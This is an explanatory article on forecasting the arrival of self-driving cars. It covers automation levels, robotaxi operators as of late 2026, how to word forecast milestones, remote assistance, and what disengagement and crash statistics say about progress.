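# Forecasting when self-driving cars will arrive from past progress and funding

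## What a self-driving forecast estimates and where the technology stands

A self-driving forecast estimates when cars will drive well enough to do without a human driver. Some forecasts give a single year, while others give a probability for each year or a range of likely dates. Car makers, investors, city planners and AI researchers have published these forecasts for two decades, and enough of the dates have now passed to check how accurate they were. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver on board, now run in parts of the United States, China and the Middle East, but most of the world's roads still have none.

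Forecasters usually start with how fast the cars have improved and how much their developers are spending, both of which they can look up. Turning those figures into an arrival date takes one calculation and several assumptions, and the date depends mostly on the assumptions.

### Distance divided by rate

A driver with 120 miles to go at 60 miles an hour expects to arrive in two hours. Technology forecasts borrow the same sum. The destination is a milestone, a precisely worded event whose date the forecaster wants to know, such as the first year in which robotaxis serve the public in fifty US cities. The distance *D* is the gap between present performance and the performance that the milestone demands. The rate *r* is how much of that gap developers close in a year, and the waiting time is

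*T* = *D* / *r*.

Reliability tends to grow by multiples, so we can measure the remaining improvement in doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that a car needs a human to intervene once every 10,000 miles, that the milestone is at most one intervention every million miles, and that engineers double the miles between interventions every year. The gap is a factor of 100, or about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6), so the wait is 6.6 years. Spending affects the wait through *r*, because more engineers, test cars and computing power should yield more doublings per year. If a larger budget raised the rate by half, the wait would shrink to 4.4 years.

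Nobody really knows how much more reliable the cars must become. Regulators and passengers decide what is reliable enough after they have seen the cars, and some hard situations are discovered only when a fleet encounters them. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, took its cars off freeways in every US market in November 2026, seventeen years after the project began. California had just barred them from the state's freeways because several had driven into active construction zones, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Zero To Sixty*. Raising the target for the imaginary car above from one million miles per rescue to ten million would lengthen its wait from 6.6 years to 10.

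The rate can change as well. Progress may slow once engineers have dealt with the common faults and only rare ones remain. If the doubling time lengthens to eighteen months, the wait is again 10 years. Progress may also speed up. On 3 November the Chinese company Baidu launched Apollo World, a simulator that generates up to 100,000 km of virtual driving a day. Baidu equates that with about three years of road testing by one car, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. How much this adds to *r* depends on whether the software improves as much from a simulated kilometre as from a real one.

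The effect of money is probably the least certain of the three. If the larger budget had raised the rate by a tenth instead of by half, the wait would have fallen only to 6 years. A good deal of spending also goes to things other than improving driving skill. Tesla plans to invest €3 billion in its German factory so that it can build up to a million Cybercabs a year there from 2029, according to the Tesla enthusiast site Teslarati in *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The Cybercab is a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. The factory investment would let Tesla build more of these cars, but it wouldn't improve the software that drives them.

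### Levels of automation and the service area

"Self-driving" covers very different machines. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the scale that most companies and regulators use to tell them apart.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Handles the rest and watches the road |
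| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road constantly and corrects errors at once |
| 3 | Does all the driving under stated conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a stated area and stated conditions, and stops safely by itself if something fails | Nothing: the car needs no driver there |
| 5 | Does all the driving anywhere a person could | Nothing |

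Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance and are already common. By July 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions, a ministry official told the Global Times for *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026). Driverless service starts at Level 4 and is far rarer. The Chinese developer WeRide sells both kinds of product, and its third-quarter filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports more than 100,000 deliveries of its system for private cars (Levels 2 and 3) and a little over 2,300 robotaxis.

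A good Level 2 car can drive for an hour without its owner touching anything, but it still needs the owner to catch its rare errors. Level 4 software has to handle every one of those errors alone. For a forecaster, that makes up nearly all of the remaining work, so Level 2 is not most of the way to Level 4.

A Level 4 car can operate without a driver only within a stated area and under stated conditions, a restriction that headlines often omit. Engineers call these limits the car's operational design domain, and they may exclude snow or fast roads. In Los Angeles, Waymo's area measured 210 square miles before the company added three more neighbourhoods in November, and riders still could not call a car to or from the city's main airport, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Such a boundary need not mark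 the limit of what the car can do. Waymo was still negotiating with airport officials, and an airport representative had earlier tied access to the completion of a much-delayed people mover. Nobody operates a Level 5 car, which would have no boundary.

A "driverless" service still involves people. Robotaxi companies have remote staff who answer a car's requests for guidance, for example about how to get round a blocked lane, but don't steer it in real time. WeRide's business abroad depends on local partners to pay for the cars and run most of the operation, while WeRide supplies the technology and the remote support.

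### From desert races to paid rides

The modern history starts with three races that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held to speed up work on driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the course ran 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, and the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, with Stanford University's in first place. In November 2007 six finished a course through a mock town with other traffic. Miles completed rose eighteenfold between the first two races, but once cars could finish the course, that measure could not show how far they were from coping with a real city. Anyone who extrapolated from it would have expected driverless taxis very soon.

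Google hired several of the winning engineers and began its own project in 2009, which became Waymo in 2016. Waymo started a paid service around Phoenix in 2018 with employees behind the wheel, and opened rides without them to the general public there in October 2020. La Nación's *Llegan a las calles autos sin asiento para el conductor* uses the earlier date for the start of Waymo's commercial driverless rides. Waymo's main American competitor was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo grew from a few markets in May 2024 to 15, and its weekly paid rides increased about tenfold, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens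 in six US cities*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

### Who operates what in December 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States, with nearly 4,000 vehicles in October, according to La Nación. Press reports from the autumn place its 15 services in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Las Vegas, Denver, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Nashville, Atlanta, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Waymo opens service in a new city in stages. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that anyone with the app could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa from 14 October. Waymo had already carried riders in those cities for months.

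Services also shrink. Waymo stopped operating in San Antonio for five months after cars got stuck on flooded roads, UA.News noted in *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. The November freeway pause came with two safety recalls, which Asianet Newsable says covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. The cars kept serving city streets, so the number of cities stayed at 15 even though the range of available trips narrowed.

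Tesla's status is less clear. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety operator in each car, and UA.News reports that it removed the operators in January 2026. But on 20 August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* only that the fleet "looks like" it is running fully autonomously, after slow progress. It seems most likely that Tesla removed the operators from some cars in January and from the rest over the following months, in which case both reports could be right.

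By November, Tesla's robotaxi service ran without staff in the car in seven cities (Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa), according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla added San Antonio later that month without disclosing whether safety operators would ride along. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people still drive its cars because Tesla lacks the permits for driverless passenger service in California. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), public rides in the Cybercab began in Austin in September and reached Dallas on 19 November, and Tesla aims to deliver the first Cybercabs to private buyers in December.

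The size of Tesla's service is still hard to determine. In mid-November, Texas had 1,507 Tesla vehicles registered for driverless operation, compared with 1,321 for Waymo, but Teslarati cautions that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Some fleets outside Austin and Dallas are tiny, with 24 cars in Fort Worth and five in Miami, according to UA.News. It also reports that Tesla's network covered fewer miles with paying passengers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first.

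Amazon's Zoox runs about 100 cars that it designed from scratch, with seats that face each other and no steering wheel. It has served the public in Las Vegas and parts of San Francisco since 2025. In Santa Monica, where it started on 19 November, only employees and their friends and families can ride so far, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Federal regulators gave Zoox the first US exemption to charge for rides in a car without a steering wheel, capped at 2,500 cars a year, as Popa (2026) reported in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*. California had not yet given its own approval in October, so the San Francisco rides were free and did not count as a robotaxi service under a strict definition that requires paying passengers. In Las Vegas, Uber's app can now send a Zoox car to a customer who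 asked for an ordinary ride. Nevada's permit for that arrangement allows Uber up to 1,000 robotaxis in the county, from Zoox and Hyundai's subsidiary Motional, as UA.News reported in *Zoox robotaxis become available in the Uber app in Las Vegas*.

In China the largest operator is Baidu's Apollo Go. Baidu (2026), in its third-quarter results, reports a "footprint" of 30 cities for the service. This is a looser count than Waymo's 15 because it includes places such as London and Hong Kong, where the cars are still being tested, as well as Shenzhen and Dubai, where passengers ride with no driver. More than 100 Apollo Go cars failed suddenly in Wuhan in March, and the authorities responded in April by suspending new robotaxi licences across the industry, an interruption that nobody could have predicted from a trend line drawn in March. They began issuing licences again, city by city, after a safety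 review that ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan's streets in July, some with safety drivers inside.

Pony AI, based in Guangzhou, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and wants 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The filing also gives its connected service area in Guangzhou as over 1,000 square kilometres, nearly twice the size of Waymo's in Los Angeles. Since September Pony AI has also carried passengers in Zagreb with no driver, but only by invitation. WeRide keeps about 600 of its robotaxis in the Middle East, mainly in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and earns more than 90 per cent of its robotaxi revenue outside China. Newer entrants are some way behind. Momenta received one of the first permits after the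 freeze, for trials in Shenzhen. In November the car maker XPeng announced passenger rides with nobody in the driver's seat, and it plans to start robotaxi operations in 2027.

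## Choosing a milestone and wording the question

When someone in 2017 asked when self-driving cars would arrive, the correct answer depended on what counted as arrival. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. Nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, and an older forecast by the market researchers S&P Global Mobility expected none before 2035. The choice between these milestones changes the answer by about fifteen years, while making the reliability target ten times stricter for the imaginary car above added a little over three.

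| Milestone | Date met | What could change the date |
|---|---|---|
| First paid ride with no driver | October 2020 at the latest | Whether rides for invited passengers count |
| Service open to anyone in one large city | October 2020 (Phoenix area) or June 2024 (San Francisco) | Whether suburbs count as a large city |
| Service in ten US cities | 24 February or 20 August 2026 | Whether a service may choose its riders |
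| Service in half of the 100 largest US cities | Not yet | Whether suburbs count as cities of their own |
| A private car that drives anywhere unsupervised | Not yet | Whether "anywhere" can mean anywhere the maker allows |
| Half of new US cars fully autonomous | Not yet | What "car", "sold" and "fully autonomous" mean |

The next argument over whether self-driving cars have arrived will probably be about privately owned cars. Tesla now offers the Cybercab to selected buyers for $29,990 plus $299 a month. It will drive itself only inside Tesla's service areas in eight cities in Texas and Florida (Potter, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*), and Tesla can redraw those areas after the sale (Muller, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab*). Teslas that customers already own may get unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the robotaxi zones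 (UA.News, 2026, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*). A private driverless car could therefore reach its owner this month without bringing the milestone in the table much closer.

The forecast date can depend on the threshold, even when everyone agrees on the event. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, has one on when Americans will have access to Level 4 or 5 driving, which appears beside a question on driverless public transport by the user skmmcj (2024). In October 2025 the median dates were 2028 for 5 per cent of the population, 2030 for 10 per cent and 2034 for 20 per cent. Only twelve people had contributed, so the six-year gap between the first and last thresholds is more informative than the dates.

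### When robotaxis reached ten cities

Waymo expanded from six metropolitan areas to ten on 24 February 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas* (2026). It added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. In the four new cities, though, only riders Waymo had invited could get a car.

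A service open to anyone took six months longer to reach ten cities. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law article from April, lists Atlanta, Austin, San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Miami as cities where anybody with a smartphone could hail a ride. Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) adds a seventh, Orlando, which opened on the same day as Miami. Nashville had opened by early July, according to Waymo (2026). Waymo then opened Dallas on 4 August, and Houston became the tenth on 20 August, when Waymo dropped its invitation list there.

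Suppose the ten cities must be among the 50 largest. If the ranking uses metropolitan areas, all ten qualify and the date stays the same. If it uses population within city limits, Orlando drops out because it has only about 300,000 residents. Las Vegas could replace it on 14 September, when Waymo launched there. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) describes that launch as open to the general public, but KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reports that Waymo was inviting riders. If riders in Las Vegas needed an invitation, the date becomes 14 October, when Waymo opened San Antonio and San Diego to everyone.

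San Jose causes a similar problem. Federal statisticians treat it as a separate metropolitan area from San Francisco, and under their definition Dallas became the tenth area on 4 August. Counting San Jose separately may also explain why Herger counted 16 areas in mid-September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) had counted 14 cities twelve days earlier, and Waymo had added only Las Vegas since, which would bring the total to 15.

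The date moves much further if robotaxis must cover half of all commutes in each city. Waymo's first Houston zone covered about 25 square miles, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026), while the city covers more than 600. The best candidate is Tesla's Austin zone, which grew to 690 square miles on 2 December and now contains about 70 per cent of the metropolitan area's residents, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). But a commute is covered only if both home and workplace are inside the zone. If jobs were spread like homes and people chose jobs regardless of distance, 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of commutes would be covered. People tend to work closer to home than that, so Austin may just have passed the 50 per cent threshold.

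It passes only if "covered" means that the zone contains the trip, not if it means that the fleet has room for the passenger. The zone contains more than a million jobs. Assuming four trips per car, half a million morning trips would need 125,000 cars, but only about 1,500 driverless Teslas are registered in Texas. Fewer than ten cities meet the test so far under either meaning.

### Three forecasting questions

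Anthony (2017) asked Metaculus users when half of new cars sold in the US would be "fully autonomous". The median answer from 242 forecasters is December 2031, with quartiles of December 2027 and February 2037. Metaculus still labels the median its latest estimate, but it is seven years out of date, because forecasting closed on 1 January 2020, before Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public. Metaculus is scheduled to settle the question in January 2030, almost two years before the median date.

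The question's title contains several unclear terms, so the resolution rule, the test that decides the answer, needs to define them. "Fully autonomous" might mean Level 4 or Level 5. American sales statistics class pickups and most sport utility vehicles as light trucks, so a strict reading of "cars" would leave out most of what Americans buy. A robotaxi that its manufacturer keeps and operates is never "sold". A Cybercab doesn't drive without its monthly subscription, so it's unclear whether one without a subscription counts as an autonomous car.

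Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025) is worded much more carefully. It counts areas with a paid ride-hailing service, open to the public, that "uses Tesla autonomous vehicles" on 31 December 2025. The rule specifies which government list of metropolitan areas to use and how to treat areas that overlap. But it makes the presence of a safety driver "immaterial" and relies on information from Tesla itself. The question closed with the answer "2 or 3", which the crowd had given a 57 per cent chance.

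That count includes the Bay Area, where Tesla's service uses human drivers. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) notes that California classes this service with chauffeured cars. A similar question on the same site, Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025), excludes service with backup drivers. Under that rule, Tesla's count would almost certainly have been zero. Somebody who read only the two headlines would have missed this difference.

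San Jose affected this question too. In November 2025 the organisers confirmed that it counted separately from San Francisco, which raised Waymo's total from five areas to six and changed the correct answer from "4 or 5" to "6 or 7". The correct answer for Tesla stayed the same, because two and three areas fell in the same range.

Good Judgment Open also asked for Tesla's count of metropolitan areas at the end of 2027, but it copied the rule text without updating the dates, so the rules still list December 2025 as when the question will be suspended. Forecasters gave a 55 per cent chance to five areas or fewer. Tesla's driverless service already covers eight cities in seven metropolitan areas, since Dallas and Fort Worth share one, and its chauffeured service adds San Francisco and San Jose.

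The programmer John Carmack has bet fellow programmer Jeff Atwood $10,000, payable to charity, that Level 5 cars will be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines a major city as any of the ten most populous in the US and requires the car to cope with all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo already serves six of those ten cities, so Carmack would have won if the bet had specified Level 4, but Atwood looks fairly likely to win with Level 5. The terms also require "zero human attention" during the journey without specifying whose. This most naturally means the passenger's attention, but the loser could argue that it includes the attention of remote staff.

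### Remote assistance

The longest-running dispute over these milestones is whether a service that relies on remote staff should count. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who made dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them every January since, thinks it should not. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he argues that people originally expected a car that went where it was told with no further human input, and that today's robotaxis fall somewhat short of that because remote staff help them. The companies do not publish how often this happens, but Brooks says it is generally believed to be every few miles. He also argues that driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because they needed no drivers' wages, and that each person on call reduces that saving. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

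Some traders reply that advising a car remotely isn't the same as driving it. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the rules of *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* exclude any service with a human "available as a backup". A trader pointed out that Waymo would fail this test. Another answered that Waymo's staff can reroute a car or send it through a construction zone but cannot take control, and the question's creator agreed that Waymo counts. A trader on *In what year will Tesla's robotaxi become commercially operational in the US?* also accepted very rare remote control, arguing that software can still be driving when a person has the power to override it. SAE's standard supports the narrower view that remote advice isn't driving. It defines remote assistance separately from remote driving and allows a Level 4 car to receive remote assistance.

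Loose wording can leave people on both sides of a question without an answer. The Manifold question *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* ruled out a "remote human driver", and traders disagreed about whether that excluded Waymo or the Chinese services. One trader who had bet on yes and another who had bet on no both sold their positions.

*Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?*, also on Manifold, offers the better test of asking what would have happened without the human. A monitor who must watch the road with a finger on a kill switch rules out Level 4, even if they never press it, because without the monitor the car might have hit a child who ran into the road. By the same test, a car that stops and waits when nobody answers its request for help is still driving itself, though it may block traffic.

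On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars waited in the intersections. Three days later, in a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

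Waymo has not disclosed how many requests there were. For illustration, if cars sent requests at one signal in ten and each took two minutes to answer, there would have been 700 requests and about 23 hours of work. Most of that work would have fallen in a single evening, on a team sized for an ordinary Saturday.

Brooks takes the episode as proof that the cars depend on people. That seems right about the service, which stalled when staff fell behind. The episode is weaker evidence about who was driving, because staff were confirming decisions the software had already made, and cars that got no answer stood still. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. A forecaster who cares about driving skill can reasonably allow remote assistance. One who cares about labour costs, or about what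 happens in an earthquake, needs to limit it, and will have trouble checking that limit until companies publish how often they use it.

### A checklist for a question that can be settled

Some questions avoid most of this trouble by being small. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022) asked about a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco in the rush hour, which anybody could have checked by trying to book one. It resolved no, as nearly all of its forecasters expected. Larger milestones need more rules:

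- Say who may be in the car, and whether staff elsewhere may advise it, steer it or do neither.
- Say who can ride. Employees, invited riders and the general public can be many months apart.
- Require payment, or state that free rides count.
- Name a published list of places and its year, and say how much of each place the service must reach.
- Set a minimum size and minimum hours. In June 2026 Tesla had roughly 50 cars in Austin and some customers waited more than half an hour, as Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported. In September its service still closed at 10 pm, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).
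- Decide what happens if a service is suspended on the day of the count.
- Name the judge and a source of evidence other than the company, with a substitute in case that source stops publishing.
- Check that the closing date, the event date and the resolution date make sense together.
- Apply the draft to the services running today. If two people get different counts, rewrite it.

A fifty-city question might then read: "On 31 December 2030, will companies be selling rides to any adult, with no staff in the car, in at least 50 of the 100 most populous US cities in the 2020 census? A city counts if the service area includes at least half its residents and the service has run on each of the previous 30 days. Remote staff may advise cars but not steer them. A named panel will decide the answer using state permits and test bookings."

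## Measuring past progress and extending the trend

A forecaster needs a record of how reliably the cars have driven so far. For most of the past decade the best public record came from California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how often self-driving was interrupted. Claims Journal (2020) called these reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure available to the American public. Waymo has since driven enough miles with nobody at the wheel to allow a more direct comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers.

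### Miles per disengagement

California's reports count disengagements, the times during testing when the automated system switches off or a human takes over. Miles driven per disengagement should rise as the software improves. Waymo's figure rose about tenfold in four years.

| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | |
| 2016 | 5,000 | 4.0 |
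| 2017 | 5,600 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 2.0 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 | 1.2 |

The first two rows convert Waymo's (2017) published rates of 0.8 and 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles. The 2017 figure comes from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) and the 2018 figure from Waymo (2019). For 2019, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a rate of 76 per million miles without naming the firm, but it is almost certainly Waymo's. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, counted 224 Waymo disengagements in 2.71 million miles over the 2018 and 2019 reporting years. Subtracting 2018 leaves about one per 13,000 miles for 2019, which matches the unnamed firm's rate.

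Over the whole period, the figure doubled about every 14 months. But more than half of the doublings came in 2016, and if the series starts one year later, the doubling time is 26 months. Five annual figures are too few to show which doubling time better predicts future progress.

Comparing companies is harder still, because each decides for itself what to count. The official definition, which VentureBeat quotes, covers failures of the technology and moments when safe operation "requires" the test driver to take over, and the company has to judge when that was required. Apple's cars averaged 1.1 miles per disengagement in 2018, the worst result in the state, according to Axios' *By the numbers* (2019). The blogger Piekniewski (2019), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*, noticed that Apple had changed its method that July. Until then it reported every event, about one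 per mile. Afterward it reported only those it considered important, 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one per 2,000 miles. Apple's average for 2019 was about 118 miles, so anyone who took the two annual averages at face value would have concluded that its cars had become a hundred times more reliable in a year.

Cruise had the most impressive figures. It went from 5,205 miles per disengagement in 2018 to nine disengagements in 863,111 miles in 2022, or one per 96,000 miles. EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* adds that eight of the nine were to prevent accidents that other drivers would have caused. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash, and regulators concluded that the company had been less than truthful about it, as Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts. Although one crash doesn't prove that the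 cars were unsafe on average, it shows that an eighteenfold improvement in miles per disengagement did not prevent the event that ended the business.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain why the number of disengagements can be a poor measure of safety. Nervous test drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and inattentive ones miss real dangers that happen to pass without harm. As the software improves, drivers also trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements may fall partly because drivers catch fewer of the remaining mistakes. Publishing the number also gives companies a reason to lower it whether or not safety improves.

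A simpler problem for forecasting robotaxis is that a disengagement hands control to a human driver, and a driverless car doesn't have one. The nearest equivalent is a request for remote assistance, but companies don't publish how often those happen, so the trend can't be followed into driverless service.

### Crashes in driverless miles

Waymo (2023) reports that its first million miles without a driver, completed by early 2023, included two collisions serious enough to report to the police, too few to estimate a rate reliably. Ride AI's *Doctors for AVs* reports that a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the breakdown by type: 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections,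 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists.

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records and traffic volumes in the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits somebody after 100 miles has done as badly as each of them, but counting crashes would make it look twice as bad. Counting vehicles raises the national human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police.

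Waymo's newest figures, published in September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of serious crashes was 95 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

These results are good evidence that the cars crash less than people do on the same streets, but much weaker evidence about how fast the cars are improving. The reduction in serious crashes was 92 per cent in Waymo's data release at 170 million miles and 94 per cent at 220 million, but each release averages over all the miles so far and all versions of the software. The latest release implies only three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate was similar in the earlier releases, the same three crashes would also produce the 92 and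 94 per cent figures, so Waymo probably recorded no new serious crashes in the last 100 million miles. At its earlier rate, that would happen by chance about one time in six. The count may also still rise, because Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has the police report. The reduction in injury crashes of any severity, which rests on about 180 events, was 82 per cent in all three releases.

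The percentages also depend heavily on how often local human drivers crash. Waymo's injury crash rate is somewhat higher in Los Angeles (0.86 per million miles) than in San Francisco (0.67). Yet its reduction relative to human drivers is 65 per cent in Los Angeles and 90 per cent in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmark in San Francisco is almost three times as high. To follow the software's progress, a forecaster should therefore track the crash rate in one city over time. The comparison with human drivers is probably still needed to predict whether a regulator will be satisfied.

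### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, because its cars have not driven far enough to tell whether their rate differs from that of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show they were as safe as people. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

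Suppose that a car has a probability *F* of a fatal failure in any one mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, a tester needs to drive so far that a car with rate *F* would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a death:

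(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*.

With *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the test requires about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The shortcut of dividing three by the rate works for any rare event, but it assumes the event never happens during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

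Showing that the cars are better than people can take much longer, because random variation hides small differences. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent lower than the human one, a tester would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes to count. That criticism is fair when the formula is applied to very safe cars, but even the simple version of the test would often fail such cars. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing.

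Prior evidence can reduce the number of test miles needed to show that self-driving cars are safe. Zhao and colleagues' earlier conference paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), starts from what an assessor already believes, for instance because engineers have separately checked the backup systems. Somebody who is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles without a death to conclude that they are at least as safe. Somebody who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. Assessors may still disagree about how sure to be beforehand, and that may be just as hard to settle.

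RAND's argument still comes up whenever Waymo publishes new results. In December 2025, Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cited it beside a neurosurgeon's claim that driverless cars are a public health breakthrough. The two are compatible because it takes far fewer miles to compare injury rates than death rates. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human injury rate, and Waymo has driven far more than that. Human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles at the national rate, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be barely distinguishable from luck. The human death rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

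Deaths are too rare to give forecasters a useful trend line. Forecasters have to track something more frequent, such as disengagements or minor crashes, and assume that deaths will decline at the same rate.

### A constant doubling time

The simplest way to extend a trend is the one used earlier for the imaginary car, with any doubling time in place of one year:

years = doubling time × log₂(target / current).

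Closing a fifty-fold gap, for example, takes 5.6 doublings, which is 7.5 years if each doubling takes 16 months and 11.3 years if each takes 24. Waymo's own record showed a doubling time of 14 or 26 months, depending on the starting year, so both assumptions would have seemed reasonable in 2020.

In February 2019, a forecaster could have calculated a gap close to fifty-fold from real data. Waymo had just reported 11,017 miles per disengagement. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. If we treat every disengagement as a crash that a human prevented, the cars had to improve 48-fold to match people. Counting from the middle of 2018, they would do so by about the end of 2025 at the faster doubling time and in 2029 at the slower one.

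Progress was faster than either forecast predicted. Waymo had two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles, or one per 500,000 miles. That is about the human rate, some three years earlier than the faster forecast predicted. The comparison is rough, because with only two collisions the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.25 to seven per million miles. Even so, the forecast would have been too late, and its doubling time may not have been the problem. Most disengagements would never have ended in a crash. Developers can reconstruct each one to see what the car would have done by itself, but the public figures include the harmless ones, which made the cars appear much further from the target than they were.

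The same method can also overestimate progress. In 2025 eWeek projected that Waymo's growth would bring it to a million rides a week by early 2026, but in May 2026 Ride AI put the number at about half a million.

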